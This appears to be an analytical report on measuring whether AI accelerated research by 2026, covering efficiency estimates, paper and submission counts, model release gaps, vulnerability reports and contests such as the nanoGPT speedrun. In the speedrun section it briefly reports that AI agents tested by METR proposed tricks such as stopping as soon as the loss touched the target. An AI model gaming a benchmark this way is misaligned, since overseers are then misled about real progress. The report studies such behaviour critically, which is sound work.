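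For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

Critics object that some of these lines start from inefficient models. When a company makes up for mediocre methods by using a lot of compute, the next company to reach the same score with less appears to have made a breakthrough. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. It is much more likely that Grok 4 used more compute than it needed.

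Scher reran the calculation without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the two a critic had singled out. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so those two models do not explain the high estimate. The individual lines still range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a good reason to prefer the median. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

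Estimates of this kind measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match something a model can already do. Even a perfect estimate of it could differ from frontier progress, which is the amount of compute that better methods save a leading company trying to do something new. Suppose a company trains the best model in the world with 10²⁶ operations, and a year later a competitor matches it with 10²⁵. Catch-up progress is tenfold. But the competitor may have trained its model on answers from the leader's model, and its total doesn't include the leader's compute. Without those answers, the competitor might have needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so only a roughly threefold gain would help a company that has nobody to copy.

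Distillation can make this difference very large. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of the compute. Followers also know that a result is possible, and they may know roughly how the leader achieved it. Reasoning also complicates the estimate, because a model can reach a higher score by working longer on each question, which saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer.

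Catch-up progress matters most to people who worry about dangerous capabilities spreading. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and warns that any legal limit on training compute would have to keep falling. Frontier progress is the relevant quantity for judging whether AI is speeding up research at the leading companies, since catch-up progress could accelerate simply because followers got better at copying.

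### Experiments on data and models

Newer models are usually larger, but an experimenter can control for this by setting the compute. Patel and Han did this for the years from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of the two to see, for example, how a 2019 model performs when trained on 2025 text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text comes from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest comes from a far larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness.

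They could not compare the models by loss because each had learned from different text. Instead, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, which are noisier than loss, and repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise. The 12.0-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from models were mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a total of 44-fold over the six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, with 1.5-fold from data and 1.2-fold from models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a similarly modest 1.6-fold a year for algorithms when data and model size stay fixed.

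The experiment's main limitation is its scale. Training a leading model already took about 10²⁵ operations in 2024, a million times as many as Patel and Han's largest model. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, so it gains a lot from careful filtering, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. The gain from data could therefore shrink at larger scales. The gain from model design could grow, because much of the work on it went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. The experiment also leaves out companies' secret methods, text written by AI, and all training after pretraining.

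These omissions could explain some of the difference between 1.9-fold and the higher estimates. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its review also notes that the tenfold figure looks strange. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Better data explains part of this gap, but Patel and Han's 44-fold gain is far below a million.

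### How a doubling can hide, and how to find it

The table lists the estimates. The "pace" column gives the yearly rise in the base-10 logarithm of efficiency. This rise doubles when progress becomes twice as fast.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Pace | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Compute for a given benchmark score, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 0.27 | Noisy scores; unknown for large models |
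| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 1.8 to 5.3, or 1.5 to 64 with other formulas |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open models at a given score, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 0.51 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Compute for a given capability score | 6 | 0.78 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10 | 1.00 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
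| MIRI | Compute to match an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 1.21 or 1.76 | 2 to 200 (80%) |

If the yearly gain rose from threefold to ninefold, the pace of progress would have doubled, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Both figures fall within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50. Tadepalli tried to narrow the range by averaging four estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on prices. The result is 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 7.5. By the same measure, the pace at the top of this range is still almost five times the pace at the bottom, so it could double twice without leaving the range.

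Comparing estimates from different methods can also show an acceleration that never happened. If someone took the 2.8-fold gain up to 2023 as the old rate and MIRI's median of 16-fold as the new one, the acceleration factor would be 2.7 (1.21 / 0.45, in orders of magnitude). All of that apparent acceleration could come from switching between measures of frontier and catch-up progress.

Researchers can avoid this problem by applying the same method to both periods. For example, suppose that the correct k in the formula with k and b is 0.168, and that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year throughout. Leading models gain 0.55 points a year at first, and 0.85 points a year after the pace of algorithmic progress doubles. The next table shows what researchers would calculate with the correct k and with the k from Llama 3.1 or Llama 2.

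| k used | Yearly gain before | Yearly gain after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22 | 259 | 1.8 |
| 0.168 (correct) | 5.9 | 34 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 15 | 2.2 |

The researchers would disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve, but they would all find that the pace had roughly doubled. A wrong k distorts the rates for both periods in a similar way, so most of the distortion cancels when they divide one rate by the other.

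Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried this kind of comparison on their own data, letting the halving time differ before and after a chosen year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was usually slightly faster in the later period, but the difference was large only when they split the data at 2017. They had too few models to detect a modest change. Using one method removes the disagreement between methods but not the scatter among models, so even a real doubling takes time to detect.

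An error that changes between the two periods does not cancel. Public estimates of training compute mostly cover pretraining, and companies have been spending more on reinforcement learning. Suppose algorithms keep improving threefold a year, but over one year companies add as much compute for reinforcement learning as they already use for pretraining, and the added compute is just as useful. Ignoring it would make the algorithmic gain look sixfold. The acceleration factor would appear to be 1.6, even though algorithms had not improved any faster.

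## Counting papers and model releases

Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires figures on training compute that companies rarely publish, but papers and model releases are public and dated, so anyone can count them. If AI doubled the amount of research and each paper still contained as much of it as before, the number of papers per month would double and then keep growing at its old rate. However, the number of papers can also double when the amount of research hasn't changed.

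### Growth before 2026

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) report that AI papers and patents both doubled about every ten years over several decades, or grew about 7% a year, while computing resources doubled every two years. They explain the difference with a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives computing power a weight of only 0.2, because payroll accounts for about 80% of the value that research organisations add. Computing resources grow 32-fold in a decade, which by itself doubles output in the formula (32^0.2 = 2).

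Patents departed from this trend without help from AI. Since 2012, they have doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk think AI research was probably getting a growing share of the world's computing resources.

Goldsmith-Pinkham's *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* compares growth in 2022–2024 with growth in 2024–2026. On arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, the number of new machine-learning papers grew 18% a year in both periods. Annual growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics. The acceleration factors, calculated from logarithmic growth rates, are 1.0 for machine learning, 1.3 for economics and 1.5 for statistics. The lack of change in machine learning is surprising because one would expect researchers in that field to adopt AI first.

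### The jumps of 2026

Combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, had 377 new papers on arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. The monthly average for 2025 was 368, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, so nearly all of the increase came within six months. At the old rate of one doubling every ten years, the monthly count would have grown by about 3.5% in that time.

STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The STOC list for 2027 has 1,665. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in two years. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel) reports that submissions doubled at NeurIPS, another machine-learning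 conference. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) gives figures for the language-processing conference ACL and the journal TMLR.

| Venue | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv combinatorics, per month | 368 (2025 average) | 743 (July 2026) | 2.0 |
| STOC | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | 2.1 |
| ICLR | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) | 3.0 |
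| NeurIPS | about 20,000 (2025) | about 40,000 (2026) | 2.0 |
| ACL, per cycle | about 10,000 | over 17,000 | 1.7 |
| TMLR, per day | about 8 | about 26 | 3.2 |

STOC changed its rules for 2027, so its two figures are not strictly comparable. Each person may now be an author of at most five submissions. Authors have to give their names, make the paper public and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it. These rules should discourage submissions, and the committee adopted the limit partly to do so. It had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. Growth would probably have been even larger under the old rules, although the explicit permission to use AI may have attracted some papers.

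The new rules also affect arXiv counts. The STOC call for papers required authors to post every submission on arXiv before the 2 November deadline. Some authors would otherwise have posted later or not at all, so arXiv's figures for theoretical computer science for autumn 2026 will be too high by an unknown amount.

### Seasons, revisions and moderation

Paper counts also vary with the time of year. In high-energy theoretical physics, researchers posted 815 papers in December 2024 and 544 in January 2025, a fall of a third, and there were similar falls in the previous two winters. Anyone comparing a January with a July should therefore check the same months of earlier years. In combinatorics, the January 2026 count was close to the 2025 average, so a seasonal low can't explain the doubling.

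These physics figures come from *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026), a blog post that first reported a 73% rise, from 659 papers in January 2025 to 1,137 in January 2026. A reader then noticed that the search used the date of each paper's latest revision, so revising a paper moved it from the month it was first posted to the month of the revision. This inflated the counts for recent months, which had gained older papers but had not yet lost many of their own. Counting by original date reduced the rise to 13%.

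Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026) reports that a real jump came later, with correctly dated submissions over three months about a third higher than in earlier years and August submissions 49% higher than a year before. Woit looked through the August papers and found no sign that they were better or more interesting than before, whereas AI was producing striking results in mathematics. This was a quick look by one critic of the field, but it suggests that similar jumps in submissions can come with better research in one field and not in another.

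Moderation also affects how many papers a server posts. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv now suspends authors for a year if they post unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. If such a rule deters or removes weak papers, the server's count can stop growing even while people write more of them.

### More papers from the same research

AI makes papers easier to write, so authors can publish results they would once have left unpublished, split one result across several papers, or submit papers that contain hardly any research. The growth in journal submissions fits this explanation. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is growth always good news* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. But some of the small journals were in that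 group only because they received unusually few submissions in 2025, and their numbers would probably have recovered anyway.

Much of the growth in submissions to machine-learning conferences comes from people who are not well established in the field. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also serving as a reviewer. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by reviewers. If they sent nearly all other papers to full review, 100 submissions of this kind would lead to about as many acceptances as 38 ordinary ones (0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375). If the 40,000 additional submissions for 2027 were all of this kind, they would count as about 15,000 ordinary ones by this measure, and the threefold rise would shrink to about 1.75-fold.

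Some submissions contain no finished research. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found 20 ICLR submissions and more than ten arXiv papers that described results as placeholders or left them blank. One paper's abstract reports a 100% success rate taken from a table whose caption says the numbers are not measurements. Shah points out that such statements do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. Twenty papers out of 60,000 is very few, but the search could find only papers that still contained this evidence when submitted. A TMLR editor questioned authors about ten weak submissions, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work.

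Accepted papers are a better measure than submissions if reviewers keep the same standards. Reviewers now use AI themselves, which could change those standards. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML, a conference with over 24,000 papers, in which some reviewers were allowed limited use of AI and others were allowed none. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, so the two groups behaved more alike than the organisers intended. The volume of papers is a bigger problem, because overworked reviewers make more random decisions, which encourages people to submit weak papers in the hope of getting lucky. Conferences also have limited space, so the number of accepted papers may stay flat even if good research increases.

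Bad papers are only part of the explanation. STOC's committee introduced its rules because AI makes it easy to write papers that solve important open problems but that their authors don't understand. Those papers contain discoveries, so they should be counted. Counts also leave out discoveries that companies keep secret. If a company hires a hundred academics and stops them from publishing, the number of papers falls even if their research speeds up.

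### Results, errors and authors

For *Where is the acceleration of science?*, published in June 2026, Brand downloaded arXiv's records for the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers, chosen at random within selected fields and years. Brand found only a slight and recent acceleration in most fields. The exception was arXiv's AI category, which had more than quadrupled in recent years. Much of that growth may come from researchers moving to a popular subject, since more than 40% of the computer science papers in the sample mention large language models.

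The number of figures, tables and theorems per paper stayed about the same, as did the number of theorems per 10,000 words, so the papers had not become richer in results. The share of papers that link to their code rose, but no faster after ChatGPT's launch than before it.

Brand also had GPT-5.4 look for errors in 4,800 proofs, with GPT-5.5 rechecking some of them. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years, and the errors included algebra slips that an AI system could easily have fixed. If many authors had been checking their proofs with AI before posting them, the errors that AI can find should have become rarer, so most authors were probably not doing this. GPT-5.4 makes mistakes of its own, but they matter less here than in most tests that use an AI judge, because this test concerns only the errors that AI can find.

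Among people who had already posted papers before 2020, output per author rose sharply when every co-author got full credit for each paper, but stayed nearly flat when Brand divided the credit among the co-authors. Under full credit, if five researchers who each write one paper a year start putting all five names on every paper, each researcher's count rises to five a year, even though the group still writes five in total.

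All of this is good evidence that AI had not greatly increased published research by the end of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the sampled abstracts and the proof comparison stop before the jumps in combinatorics and physics. Repeating the analysis on papers from summer 2026 would show whether the additional combinatorics papers contain as many results and as few errors as earlier ones.

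### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, almost as many as arXiv's combinatorics section received in July. OpenAI posted them on GitHub, so a count based on arXiv would miss them. Adding them to a monthly series for a field of that size would create a spike in October that looked like the start of a rapid acceleration, followed by a drop in November.

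The number 722 is also a poor measure of what the model achieved. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts concern 372 problems, about two manuscripts per problem. Some depend on others, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one also undermined two that relied on it. The release date is misleading too, since it records when OpenAI chose to publish. One of the withdrawn manuscripts has 18 September in its file name.

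To judge acceleration, it is better to record the release as one event with 372 problems and to calculate any trend with and without it. A second release would help, especially if OpenAI said how many problems the model had attempted. This time the model tried about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. If a later model tried the same problems, the change in that percentage would be more informative than the number of manuscripts.

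Even correct results may take years to have their full effect on mathematics. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the company's release "the beginning, not the completion". Other researchers still have to understand the proofs and build on them, but a count of papers gives a proof that nobody reads the same weight as one that others use.

### The gaps between major models

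Model releases are much rarer than papers, and companies decide what to call a new generation. The table uses whole-number generations. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) gives the latest OpenAI date.

| Company | Models | Gaps in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 29, 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 4, 8, 14, 13 |
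| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), Gemini 2.0 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 12, 11 |

OpenAI's pace seems to have more than doubled, but most of this apparent acceleration depends on how it named its models. If it had used the name GPT-5 for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, and kept the same date for GPT-6, the gaps between major versions would have been 23 and 19 months.

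Anthropic's gaps cast more doubt on this measure. METR estimates that the company's models have been improving at about twice the earlier pace, yet the latest gap between generations is only a month shorter than the one before. Counting intermediate versions, but not small models or minor updates, does show an increase, from three releases in each of 2023 and 2024 to five in 2025.

Google's intermediate versions make the gaps between its Gemini releases irregular. Gemini 1.5 came two months after Gemini 1.0, Gemini 2.0 ten months after that, Gemini 2.5 three months later, and Gemini 3 eight months after Gemini 2.5. The last two gaps average five and a half months and the two before them average six, but with so few releases, this difference is not evidence of acceleration.

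### More releases without faster progress

Suppose a company's models improve by 12 points a year on a capability index. The company can release two models a year that are each 6 points better than the last, or four that are each 3 points better. Progress looks twice as fast under the second schedule if you count releases, but the models are equally good at the end of the year.

Companies can release models more often by publishing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, or by selling variants of one model for coding, speed or low cost. A company may also hurry out a finished model when a rival has just released one.

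Releasing models sooner after training can temporarily raise the measured rate of progress. If the company in the example cuts its delay from six months to two, the public gets each model four months earlier, which raises the public series once, by 4 points. These delays can last months. Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, but the public didn't get a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, until June.

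Faster coding does not automatically lead to more releases. Brand cites work on software production by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases.

Compute matters at least as much as the speed of the staff. The Chinese company Moonshot has been training its models in overseas data centres, where it can use chips that the United States does not let it import. A new American rule restricts this access. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, reported from unnamed sources that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the access entirely. Moonshot's researchers would have the same AI tools as before, so the whole delay would come from lost compute. By the same logic, a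 company that quickly gained compute could release models more often without any help from AI. (This is a forecast and not an observed delay, and a company subject to export controls may have reasons to talk up or play down their effect.)

### Google's claim about Gemini

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Kavukcuoglu can see the lab's internal records but also has an interest in presenting Google's AI as powerful. In October, the lab's own index of progress had shown no significant acceleration.

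Release dates alone can't show whether AI is speeding up research, because adding chips can shorten the time between models by almost as much. Suppose a new Gemini takes nine months: four for research and coding, three for pretraining, and two for further training and tests. If AI halves the time for research and coding, the next model takes seven months. If Google instead doubles the number of chips and thereby halves the time for pretraining, it takes seven and a half.

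Google could test the claim by publishing how long each stage took for its last several models, along with the compute it used. If AI is responsible, the stages that consist mostly of coding and analysis should have shortened after Google's staff got better AI tools, and by more than the stages spent mostly waiting for chips. The models' gains per year should also have grown. If Google releases Gemini models twice as often but each improves half as much on the last, its rate of progress hasn't changed.

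## Contests and problem lists with a fixed target

Some public contests have kept the same goal and the same hardware for years. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, always on eight chips of the same type. Because nobody can add chips, a faster time has to come from better methods. Each record has a date, and the records measure progress more cleanly than a count of papers does. An author can raise a paper count by splitting one result into several papers, but splitting an improvement into several records doesn't change the total time saved. Weak entries don't affect the series because they don't break the record.

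Old lists of open problems have a similar advantage, because nobody who drew up a list in 1998 could have chosen its problems to suit today's AI.

Neither kind of series controls for effort. If twice as many people enter a contest, or one very good programmer takes it up as a hobby, records will fall faster without any help from AI.

### Software flaws

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published METR's survey of discoveries on 14 August 2026, according to the list in METR's *Notes*. They looked for a change of slope around January 2026, the point from which they thought AI's effects might be visible. Only the number of reported software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. Cunningham and Rush call their observations very loose, and AI agents collected and analyzed the data.

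The table shows how many vulnerabilities four software projects disclosed. The last column is the annualized 2026 figure divided by the 2025 total.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 |

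AI accounts for much of the rise at the two small projects. Of curl's 36 reports, 15 are linked to AI, 14 of them only because the finder works for an AI security company. At OpenSSL, AI found 18 of the 39 reported flaws, and people with ties to AI found another 9. Without these reports, curl's rate would still be about five times the 2025 level and OpenSSL's more than three times. Some of the remaining finders may have used AI without mentioning it. Others may have started looking because they feared that attackers with AI would find the flaws first.

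These series are counts, so they share some weaknesses with counts of papers. A trivial flaw adds as much to the total as a dangerous one. Of curl's 15 AI-linked reports, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. But curl's more serious flaws also increased, from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

METR cites the security company VulnCheck, which found that reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Many of the additional vulnerabilities may be of little use to attackers. Exploitation may also catch up, since it often comes months or years after disclosure.

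### Open problems before and after autumn 2026

The survey's five lists of open mathematics problems together contain about 230 entries, and solutions are rare. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems has the steadiest record, with 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. Since Green revised it in December 2025, people and AI systems have solved two more problems and half of another. AI contributed to one of the two full solutions and to the half solution. This pace is only slightly faster than before, and the increase could easily be luck.

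Paul Erdős left many more problems, and solutions to them do seem to have accelerated. However, METR had to guess the date of each solution from the year of the paper it appeared in, and the list's maintainer warns against using the list this way. METR also cannot explain why the resulting series speeds up in 2024.

The evidence became stronger in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Anthropic's announcement, which METR quotes, a staff member who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. METR's charts still count the problem as open. The hypothesis appears on three of the five lists: David Hilbert's from 1900, Stephen Smale's from 1998 and the Millennium Prize Problems from 2000.

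The proof matters most for Smale's list of 18 problems. Only four had been solved by the end of 2025, about one every seven years. At least two more were solved in 2026, counting this proof and an earlier counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by a mathematician working with Claude Fable. At the old rate, two solutions in one year would happen by chance about once a century. This calculation somewhat overstates the case, because someone who searches several lists for the most striking change will find one more often than that.

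OpenAI's October manuscripts cover more problems than all five lists combined. Calculating an acceleration factor from them is hard because it requires knowing how fast mathematicians had been solving the 4,000 problems the model tried.

### Seven series on optimisation

| Series | What stays fixed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Opponent, computer and time limit | About 50 Elo points a year from 2013 to 2026 |
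| Gurobi, a program for planning problems | Computer and set of problems | Speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | The mathematical question | 2.8074 in 1969, 2.3755 in 1990, 2.3713 in 2024 |
| MIPLIB, a library of planning problems | The problems | Most new solutions in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Hutter Prize for compressing text | The text, and limits on time and memory | No new record since October 2023 |
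| CIFAR-10 speedrun | One chip and 94% accuracy at classifying images | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by 23% |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Eight chips and a target loss | 45 minutes in May 2024, 81 seconds in April 2026 |

Three of these series could hardly have revealed an acceleration in 2026. The data include no Gurobi release after 2025, and the Hutter Prize record and the matrix-multiplication exponent change so rarely that even a doubled pace could go unnoticed for years. The exponent determines how quickly the work of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) grows with their size. Doubling the size multiplied the work by 7.0 under the 1969 record, by 5.19 under the 1990 record and by 5.17 under the latest one. The finding of no clear acceleration therefore rests mainly on the other four series.

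Stockfish is the most informative of them. Each development version plays 20,000 games against the same old version, which makes even small gains measurable. A gain of 50 Elo points in a year means this year's engine would take about 57% of the points in a match against last year's. Stockfish's progress shows no sign of speeding up, but there is also little sign that its developers rely on AI. They have credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

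In the CIFAR-10 contest, AI set the latest official record, but people had made improvements of that size before. A later claim of 1.828 seconds is unofficial, and METR notes concerns that the entry exploits the wording of the rules.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

Of the seven, the nanoGPT speedrun is the closest to an AI company's work because it is a small version of pretraining. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text is at most 3.28. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 3.8%. The target comes from a 2024 training run that reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in 45 minutes.

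ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), a copy of the contest's own description, gives the rules as they stood in early 2025. Contestants may change the model and the training method but not the stream of text. Loss varies from run to run, so they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target. If it did not, results as good as theirs should have less than a 1% chance of occurring. The organisers left out a run of 2.77 minutes because it split the text into tokens differently. They also changed the timing rules in February 2025, which raised the time of the existing record from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes. Even a fixed target needs an occasional correction of this kind.

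METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by the source of their ideas. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention: Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. From January 2025 onwards, a third were inventions. The rapid early progress was therefore mostly catching up with published research, so 2024 is a poor baseline for judging later years.

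Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the times before and after each record, and these four cut the time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%. From the first AI record to the end of METR's data, AI contributed to 9% of the records and 6% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. METR rated none of the four as deep, although one AI system found that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's, and nobody has published how many failed attempts came before them.

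By August, METR had counted five AI contributions, but the count may be incomplete. In a social media post, Wang (2026) described a system from the company Recursive that cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June. Brunborg's list has no record at 77.34 seconds, so the contest may have adopted the changes in another form or not at all. Contestants may also use coding assistants without crediting them.

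Tests of agents working alone show more clearly what AI can add. In July, METR let six models try to improve the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 and five days on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly as much as one or two human contributions. METR estimates that each 1% takes people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some rejected ideas were closer to tricks, such as stopping when the loss first reached the target.

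Newer models do better in a related contest to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks in the spring and reduced the human best of 2,990 steps to 2,930. In a later test by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 started from 3,290 steps and reached 2,726 in just under nine days, but the human record had fallen to 2,600 by then. Tests that start from an old record can overstate a model's ability, because its training data may include solutions people found later. METR found such contamination in runs that started from an early nanoGPT record.

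### Whether the speedrun accelerated

The NanoGPT speedrun record hardly moved between January and August 2025 but has fallen regularly since. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from the early part of this decline, none of which saved more than about four seconds. Two records in the autumn of 2026 cut the time by much more. The first combined several changes and lowered it from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg then reported a run of 6.7 seconds on 28 October.

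| Period | Start | End | Yearly speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 3.0 minutes | about 70-fold |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | 179.8 seconds | 81.2 seconds | 1.9-fold |
| April to October 2026, without Brunborg's run | 81.2 seconds | 39.9 seconds | about 4-fold |
| April to October 2026, with Brunborg's run | 81.2 seconds | 6.7 seconds | about 150-fold |

The acceleration factor for the six months after April 2026, compared with the period from February 2025 to April 2026, is about 2 without Brunborg's run and between 7 and 8 with it. If the baseline starts in September 2025, when the record was still around 170 seconds, the factor without the run is only about 1.3. Compared with 2024, progress excluding the run has slowed. An analyst could defend any of these baselines except perhaps the last, so it is better to choose one before seeing the result.

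Brunborg's run also shows how a contest can change while its target stays fixed. The eight-chip machine also contains ordinary processors, which earlier contestants left mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table showing which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The run uses more of the same hardware and draws on far more text than the 0.73 billion tokens needed for the record in early 2025. This one idea cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. Until more records follow, this one drop is not evidence that the rate of progress has changed.

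Changes in human effort are just as hard to rule out. METR found that 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speed-up, so the pace depends on whether a few people have time for the contest. One of the two contributors METR interviewed became active in September or October 2025, as the steady gains began. Coding agents were also improving around then, and METR thinks unreported AI use could conceivably explain the faster progress.

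A record of working hours would help separate these explanations. METR estimates that each 1% reduction in training time took about the same effort as the time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If AI were making contributors more productive, the hours per 1% should have fallen. But the estimate relies on two people's memories and an AI model's guesses from the code, so it is too rough to reveal a modest change.

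The speedrun should be quite sensitive to such a change because contestants, unlike a company's researchers, need little computing power for their experiments. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 in total on computing for their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. If AI doubled what contestants could do in an hour, and they kept working the same hours, the slope should nearly double.

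### Why some fields accelerated and others did not

Besides spending, difficulty and secrecy, METR suggests a fourth possible reason for the differences between fields, the quality of the data.

Spending explains at least part of the rise in vulnerability reports. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws, while METR estimates that all the human work on the nanoGPT speedrun up to April 2026 was worth only about $250,000. But more spending on agents alone would probably not have closed the gap. In METR's July test, each doubling of spending improved the better models' results by roughly the same small amount. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek also remarked that speedruns had used a great many tokens with little result.

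Companies could plausibly be keeping secret any methods that make AI cheaper to train or run, because they profit from doing so. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing leading language models, so outsiders may have weaker tools than the company's own staff. But secrecy can't explain the results for Stockfish, whose code is public, and Gurobi's makers have good reason to advertise a faster product.

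Data quality is the least convincing of the four explanations. METR suggests that poor records hide a real acceleration, but the Erdős problems show an acceleration with some of the worst data in the survey, and Stockfish, whose data is among the best, shows none. Sparse data does explain why we can learn so little from a few of the series.

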